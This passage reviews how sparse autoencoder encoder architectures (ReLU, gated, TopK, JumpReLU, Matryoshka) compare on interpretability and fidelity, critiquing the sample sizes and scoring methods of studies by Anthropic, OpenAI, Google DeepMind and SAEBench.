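Anthropic's later method was easier to train in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial experiments. A wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 close to the true value. This helps in finding a good L0 but makes it harder to reach a different one for a controlled comparison. A loss with an L0 target, like that of *Gemma Scope 2*, suits such comparisons better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this kind of loss on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It brought L0 close to each target, with about the same fidelity as their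 standard loss.

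## Results by encoder architecture

Comparisons of randomly sampled latents have found little difference in interpretability between gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty did about as well in some studies and worse in others, partly because the studies matched the dictionaries in different ways. Most of the samples were too small to rule out moderate differences.

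### Gated and ReLU dictionaries rated by people

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the gated encoder in 2024, they ran a blind comparison with ReLU. They drew 150 latents from dictionaries for Pythia 2.8B and 192 from dictionaries for Gemma 7B, half gated and half ReLU. The dictionaries were trained on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma.

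Twelve raters took part, five for Pythia and seven for Gemma. For each latent, they wrote down any explanation they could find for its behaviour, especially its strongest activations, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no".

The analysis then paired each gated latent with a ReLU latent from the same model, layer and site that the same rater had judged, which removed differences in strictness between raters. Across the 171 pairs, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, one-sided p = 0.06). Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated latents are at least comparable to ReLU latents, but that they cannot tell from the data whether gated latents are better.

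A difference of 0.13 would correspond to a rise of 6.5 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers if the gated encoder only turned "no" latents into "yes" latents, or 13 points if it only turned "maybe" into "yes". Either increase would matter to someone choosing an encoder, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a useful one. Based on the width of the interval, a two-sided test would need about 500 pairs, roughly three times as many as the study had, to detect a true difference of 0.13 with 80% power.

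The ReLU dictionaries in these experiments also had 50% more latents than the gated ones, to make up for the extra compute that gated training needs. If greater width makes latents slightly easier to interpret, this would have favoured ReLU.

### TopK and ReLU with n-gram explanations

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU differently because they were concerned that automated scoring favors descriptions that are too broad. In OpenAI's earlier work on neurons, one neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well. The problem gets worse as latents become more specific. Testing English descriptions on enough text to expose such errors took too much computation, so they adapted Neuron to Graph, which needs less. It explains a latent as a collection of n-grams, short token sequences in which some positions can be wildcards.

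The method starts from up to 16 random passages that activate the latent. It cuts each passage from the left to find the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one by one with padding and turns a position into a wildcard if the token there makes no difference. It tests the result on another 16 random activations.

An explanation's recall is the share of the latent's firings that its n-grams match, and its precision is the share of n-gram matches on which the latent fires. One latent's explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

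On GPT-2 Small, at the same width and a similar L0, TopK explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU explanations and slightly lower precision (more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure). In a hypothetical case where ReLU explanations had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.40, factors of 0.9 and 1.5 would give TopK a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.60, raising the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.65.

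Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious firings. ReLU lets through weak false positives that TopK mostly removes, and n-grams from other passages won't match them. The test can detect the difference because it samples activations at random, whereas many other tests oversample the strongest ones.

Higher recall could also mean that TopK latents respond to simpler patterns. N-grams would explain a latent for sarcasm poorly, even if it fired consistently. The results by layer show this bias, since n-grams explained latents from early layers better, but later layers did better in a search for latents that matched known concepts such as sentiment. The TopK advantage is therefore good evidence that token patterns predict the firing of TopK latents better, but weaker evidence that a larger share of them have a meaning a person could state.

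#### Trends with width and K

N-gram explanations generally worked best for dictionaries with more latents and a smaller K. The exception was a dictionary of 2,048 latents with K = 512, whose latents were easy to explain because many fired on a large share of tokens. On average, a latent in that dictionary fires on a quarter of tokens (512/2,048). If a latent fires on 90% of tokens, the explanation "fires on everything" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, but gives almost no information about the latent.

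Gao and colleagues also predicted each latent's activation from its n-grams, decoded the predictions in place of the real activations and measured how well GPT-2 Small then predicted text. Wider and sparser dictionaries did better here too. This test is stricter than an average explanation score because latents with clear but incomplete explanations leave parts of the reconstruction missing.

The trends were less clear with another explanation score, for which the team drew 400 random latents from each dictionary. In the team's own inspection, most latents for GPT-2 Small seemed interpretable even on random activations, but a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially for GPT-4, did not yet show a single clear meaning. The share of interpretable latents found in a small language model may therefore not hold for a large one with the same encoder.

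### Anthropic's comparisons in 2024

In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team compared standard ReLU dictionaries with gated and TopK ones, mainly to check whether better fidelity came with less interpretable latents. This had happened earlier that year, when the team replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for strong activations. Fidelity at a given L0 improved, but the latents became much harder to interpret.

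Team members scored 100 latents without knowing which dictionary each came from. They rated consistency from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions), and complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a theme that unites diverse contexts). They included complexity so that an encoder would not look good only because its latents respond to single words. They found no discernible difference between the dictionaries and concluded that any difference must be slight.

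The sample is too small to support a conclusion that strong. If the 100 latents came in equal numbers from four dictionaries and the scores had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two dictionaries would be about 0.55 points on the five-point scale. Anthropic says its own error bars are probably too narrow, because a few unintelligible latents can change the average a lot.

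The raters also did not see the weakest activations. Gated and TopK latents look noticeably different from ReLU latents in that range, so showing these activations would have revealed the encoder. Omitting them kept the comparison blind, but it also excluded the range where the n-gram results suggest that TopK and ReLU differ most.

In a second test, a language model described 200 to 250 latents from each of four dictionaries and predicted their activations from the descriptions. A gated dictionary and a TopK dictionary with K = 20 scored as well as a ReLU dictionary that was sparser and had a much larger reconstruction error. Anthropic considers this consistent with progress in interpretability, but notes that the task may be easier when a latent has few weak activations.

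#### Six variants and three scores

Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported a larger comparison of six SAE variants. The standard dictionary had about 260,000 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. Claude 3 Haiku was the judge, and the team used two new tests on which guessing would score 50%.

In the sort test, the judge sees the strongest examples for two latents, then decides which of the two another passage activates. The team paired latents at random, so the two usually had unrelated meanings, and a vague idea of each could be enough to choose correctly.

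The contrastive test is more demanding. A language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a certain concept, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm or the number 7. The team looks for latents that fire on only one of the sentences, and the judge uses each latent's examples to predict which one. This can reveal gaps in a latent's coverage, such as when a latent that seems to represent flowers fires on one kind of flower but not another. Because the test selects latents that respond to the chosen sentences, it favours frequent ones and does not estimate the interpretable share of a whole dictionary.

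The team calculated the contrastive score both with and without extra weight on strong activations. The newer variants did better than standard ReLU on both versions and on the sort score, but the team could not distinguish the newer variants from one another. Anthropic advises against reading much into the small differences between them, since the tests are probably not precise enough to rank them.

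The way the team chose its scores makes this agreement less informative. It tried many candidates and kept those that improved when the training loss of standard dictionaries fell. The team expected a lower loss to go with better latents, which may be right, but it would have been unlikely to keep a score that showed interpretability failing to improve with fidelity.

#### Equal error or equal sparsity

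In the June test, a ReLU dictionary scored as well on interpretability as dictionaries with newer encoders, but in August ReLU scored worse. Both results could be right, because the two tests compared ReLU with the other encoders at different levels of sparsity and error. In June, the ReLU dictionary had fewer latents firing per input (a lower L0) and a much larger reconstruction error than the others. In August, the team plotted interpretability scores against reconstruction error, and a ReLU dictionary needs more firing latents than the others to reach the same error.

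Suppose that the interpretable-latent rate depends only on L0 and is 80% at an L0 of 40 and 74% at an L0 of 80. At many sites, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated dictionaries needed only half the L0 of ReLU dictionaries for the same fidelity. If a gated dictionary reaches a given fidelity with an L0 of 40 and a ReLU dictionary needs 80, the comparison looks like this:

| What the experimenter matches | L0 of the gated dictionary | L0 of the ReLU dictionary | Rates | Difference |
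|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 40 | 40 | 80% and 80% | 0 points |
| Fidelity | 40 | 80 | 80% and 74% | 6 points |

In this example, someone who needs a certain level of fidelity would be right to prefer the gated dictionary, even though its encoder would not make latents more interpretable at the same sparsity.

### The JumpReLU study

The 2024 paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs has the largest comparison of gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on random latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers. They trained every dictionary on 8 billion tokens, enough for training to converge, so differences in training length are unlikely to explain the results.

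#### Human ratings

Five raters judged whether latents had mostly one meaning, and their shares of "yes", "maybe" and "no" were similar for all three encoders. Each rater judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, in random order, for a total of 405 ratings. They saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The team chose 27 dictionaries per encoder by taking those with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150 at each layer and site.

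With 135 ratings per encoder and an interpretable share $R$ near 70%, the 95% margin on the difference between two encoders is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2R(1-R)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{135}} \approx 0.11$$

So a difference of up to about 11 percentage points could pass for chance. If one encoder's true rate were 70% and another's 80%, a study of this size would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. The margins are much wider for any part of the data:

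| Comparison of two encoders | Ratings per encoder | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All dictionaries | 135 | ±11 points |
| Dictionaries at one L0 | 45 | ±19 points |
| Dictionaries at one L0 and one site | 15 | ±33 points |

The ratings therefore could not show whether, for example, JumpReLU is better at an L0 of 20 and TopK is better at 150. These opposite effects could cancel out in the pooled results.

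Every rater judged the same number of latents from each encoder, so comparing the encoders within each rater could give a somewhat smaller margin of error. Reducing the margin to ±5 points only by collecting more ratings would take about 650 ratings per encoder, almost five times as many as the study had.

#### Simulation scores

In the much larger automated part of the study, Google's Gemini Flash described 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries, about 51,000 per encoder. The team gave it sequences that activated each latent to different degrees, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then calculated a simulation score for each latent from Gemini Flash's predictions.

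The mean score was slightly higher for JumpReLU dictionaries than for gated ones, and apparently slightly higher again for TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the improvement small but notable, and point out that scores varied far more within each encoder than between encoders. With so many latents, the choice of latents is unlikely to explain the small differences between the means, but the way the team calculated the scores could.

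Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same sequences it had used to write the description. It did not see the true activations while predicting, but a description can fit those sequences and fail on others. If a latent responds to legal language but its examples are all about tenancy, the description "rental agreements" would score well. Every sequence also activated the latent somewhere, so the test did not check whether a description would wrongly predict activation on unrelated text.

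The scores for each encoder also combine five or six sparsity levels. If the levels differed between encoders, the encoder with sparser dictionaries would have an advantage, because scores tend to be higher at low L0.

As a baseline, the team scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights on the layer-20 residual stream. Its scores were clearly above zero on average, though much lower than the trained dictionaries' scores. But distinguishing learned latents from random directions is much easier than ranking three well-trained encoders.

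Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that latents from the three encoders are similarly interpretable, and recommend JumpReLU as a mild improvement because of its fidelity and because it takes less compute to train. They report very similar results from preliminary experiments on Pythia models. "Similarly interpretable" is a fair summary of the ratings if "similarly" allows for a real difference of several percentage points.

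### Seven architectures in *SAEBench*

Karvonen and colleagues' controlled suite is better for comparing encoders at the same width and a similar L0. On most of its eight measures, architectures differed most clearly at a width of 65,000.

Automated interpretability is one of the measures with no clear winner. Karvonen and colleagues plot the scores for every architecture against L0 but do not give figures or name a best or worst encoder. Interpretability is not among the measures on which they report that Matryoshka BatchTopK did best or ReLU did worst. They also note that in earlier studies automated scores often failed to separate architectures. Their other measures give much clearer rankings:

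| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity at an L0 below 100 | BatchTopK, followed by TopK | ReLU |
| Automated interpretability | None named | None named |
| Absorption | Matryoshka BatchTopK | ReLU |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka BatchTopK | ReLU |
| Spurious correlation removal | Matryoshka BatchTopK | ReLU |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Matryoshka BatchTopK | ReLU |
| Sparse probing with one latent | Matryoshka BatchTopK at typical L0 values, ReLU above 200 | None named |

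Ranked from best to worst fidelity at low L0, the architectures were BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka BatchTopK, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth on fidelity but was best at keeping general and specific concepts apart, and it led by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Gated dictionaries had better fidelity than p-annealing ones but consistently more absorption.

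No encoder clearly wins on interpretability, although the other measures clearly separate the same dictionaries. The encoders may produce equally interpretable latents, or the score may be insensitive to the differences between them. The soft-frozen dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues give some support to the second explanation, because they scored almost as well as a normal dictionary. An encoder that learned much better decoder directions might likewise score only slightly higher.

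Matching width and L0 does not fully remove the effect of firing frequency. It fixes the average frequency, but two encoders can spread their firings over the latents very differently. In the June 2024 comparison, Anthropic counted the latents that fired on more than one token in 1,000:

| Dictionary | L0 | Latents firing on more than 1 in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 38 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 4,998 |
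| TopK | 20 | 2,855 |
| TopK | 50 | 8,076 |

The gated dictionary had almost 14 times as many of these latents as the ReLU dictionary at nearly the same L0. If firings are independent, a latent that fires on one token in 1,000 activates on about 12% of random 128-token passages. As in comparisons of widths, random passages that activate the latent can shift the *SAEBench* score even if the judge is equally accurate for both encoders.

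### Activation function or training loss

The name of an encoder stands for both an activation function and a way of training it, and most comparisons change the two together. If TopK latents were more interpretable than ReLU latents, the cause could be the cut-off that removes weak outputs, the missing L1 penalty or the auxiliary loss for dead latents. Some pairs of architectures make the causes easier to separate:

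| Pair | The same in both | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Gated and JumpReLU | The function that the encoder can compute | Loss |
| BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK | Activation rule | Reconstruction loss |
| TopK and BatchTopK | Form of the loss | Whether K applies per token or per batch |
| ReLU with L1 and ReLU with tanh | Activation function | Sparsity penalty |
| ReLU and TopK | Linear encoder and decoder | Activation rule and loss |

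A gated encoder with shared weights computes the same function as a JumpReLU encoder, so any consistent difference between their latents must come from training. In the JumpReLU study, people rated the two about equally interpretable, although the JumpReLU dictionaries had better fidelity and more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. The training loss can therefore change fidelity and firing frequencies without a visible change in human ratings, at least with 135 ratings per encoder.

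In the gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested more directly what training contributes. They took a trained ReLU dictionary for a one-layer model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for the strength of each latent. The result had the same form as a gated SAE and no longer shrank its activations, but it gained only a small part of the fidelity advantage of a fully trained gated dictionary. Most of the advantage must therefore have come from learning better directions.

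Letting the auxiliary loss term update the decoder worsened fidelity, even though the encoder was unchanged. Giving the gate and the strength calculation completely separate weights made the encoder more flexible but slightly lowered fidelity. These experiments measured only fidelity, so they cannot show which part of gated training affects interpretability.

In early 2024, the tanh penalty produced many uninterpretable latents that fired very often. By August, Anthropic found that tanh dictionaries had about as many frequent latents as other variants, and that these were roughly as interpretable. The team's best guess was that general changes to its training method had solved the problem, but it had not tested the changes individually. Differences attributed to an architecture may therefore be due to the training method used at the time.

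"ReLU" also refers to several training recipes. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues used Anthropic's 2023 design, which fixes the length of the decoder directions and periodically restarts dead latents. The ReLU dictionaries of Karvonen and colleagues follow a revised Anthropic recipe from April 2024. Part of TopK's advantage in the n-gram test could come from the older ReLU baseline.

#### Changing the activation rule after training

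To study fidelity, Gao and colleagues changed the activation rule of trained ReLU dictionaries without changing their weights. They trained the dictionaries with a weak L1 penalty, then kept only the largest outputs or zeroed those below a fixed threshold. This sometimes gave better fidelity than training with a stronger penalty to reach the same L0, so some of the weakness of sparse ReLU dictionaries comes from the stronger penalty.

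The same approach could settle why TopK did better in the n-gram test. An experimenter would score four versions with the same width and L0:

| Weights from | ReLU rule | TopK rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training with ReLU and L1 | Original ReLU dictionary | ReLU dictionary without its weak outputs |
| Training with TopK | TopK dictionary with a threshold that sets L0 | Original TopK dictionary |

A TopK dictionary switched to ReLU needs a threshold, because a plain ReLU would let through many more outputs than TopK did in training. If removing the weak outputs made ReLU latents as easy to explain as TopK latents, the activation rule would be enough to explain TopK's advantage, and users of old ReLU dictionaries could improve them without retraining. If a gap remained, training with TopK must have produced better directions. The comparison would have to use random samples from the whole activation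 range, because the strongest examples would look nearly the same under either rule.

### How competition between latents affects TopK

The activation rule can affect reliability even if two encoders have learned the same directions. In a TopK dictionary, whether a latent fires depends on the outputs of the others. Suppose K is 2 and a sentence produces encoder outputs of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The second latent fires. If a paraphrase raises the third output to 1.0, the second latent no longer fires, although its output is still 0.9. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would fire on both versions.

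*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports a systematic problem in TopK dictionaries, where latents that look interpretable on their strongest examples can stop firing when the text is paraphrased. These failures are concentrated in rare latents, and a latent's distance from the TopK cut-off predicts them. The paper proposes fixing this with pairwise rank stabilization, which targets changes in the order of latents between a text and its paraphrase.

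Like other losses of sensitivity, these failures hardly affect the usual interpretability scores. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* recommends reporting latent reliability alongside reconstruction and the number of latents, because reliability can worsen as the other two improve.

A paraphrase can still switch off a latent in an encoder that uses a threshold, for example if the latent's output is 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as width increased for all seven *SAEBench* architectures, including those without a top-K rule, so competition among latents for the top K places cannot be the only cause. A direct test would apply a top-K rule and a threshold separately to the same trained weights, set the threshold to give the same L0, and count how often a paraphrase switches off a latent in each version.

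### The design of *Gemma Scope 2*

By December 2025, there was little reason to choose an encoder by its interpretability score alone. *Gemma Scope 2*, which McDougall and colleagues released that month, combined JumpReLU with the Matryoshka loss to limit absorption, an L0 target to control sparsity, and a penalty on very frequent latents.

JumpReLU suits this kind of combination because its sparsity comes from the loss. It also needs only one forward and backward pass per training step and doesn't need to sort outputs. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that changing the JumpReLU loss could reduce the number of latents that activate very often, but found it hard to see how to do the same with TopK. They warned that this change might reduce fidelity. Gated dictionaries have fewer of these latents, and their lower fidelity may be close to the best possible without them.

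The evidence for adding the Matryoshka loss to JumpReLU dictionaries is indirect, because Karvonen and colleagues tested it with BatchTopK. There it greatly improved the separation of concepts and slightly lowered fidelity. A trained BatchTopK dictionary works like a JumpReLU dictionary with one shared threshold, so the benefit may well carry over. However, *Gemma Scope 2* also gives each latent its own threshold and penalises frequent firing, and either could change which latents are interpretable. Measuring the effect on the interpretable-latent rate would require comparing JumpReLU dictionaries with and without each addition, at the same width and L0.
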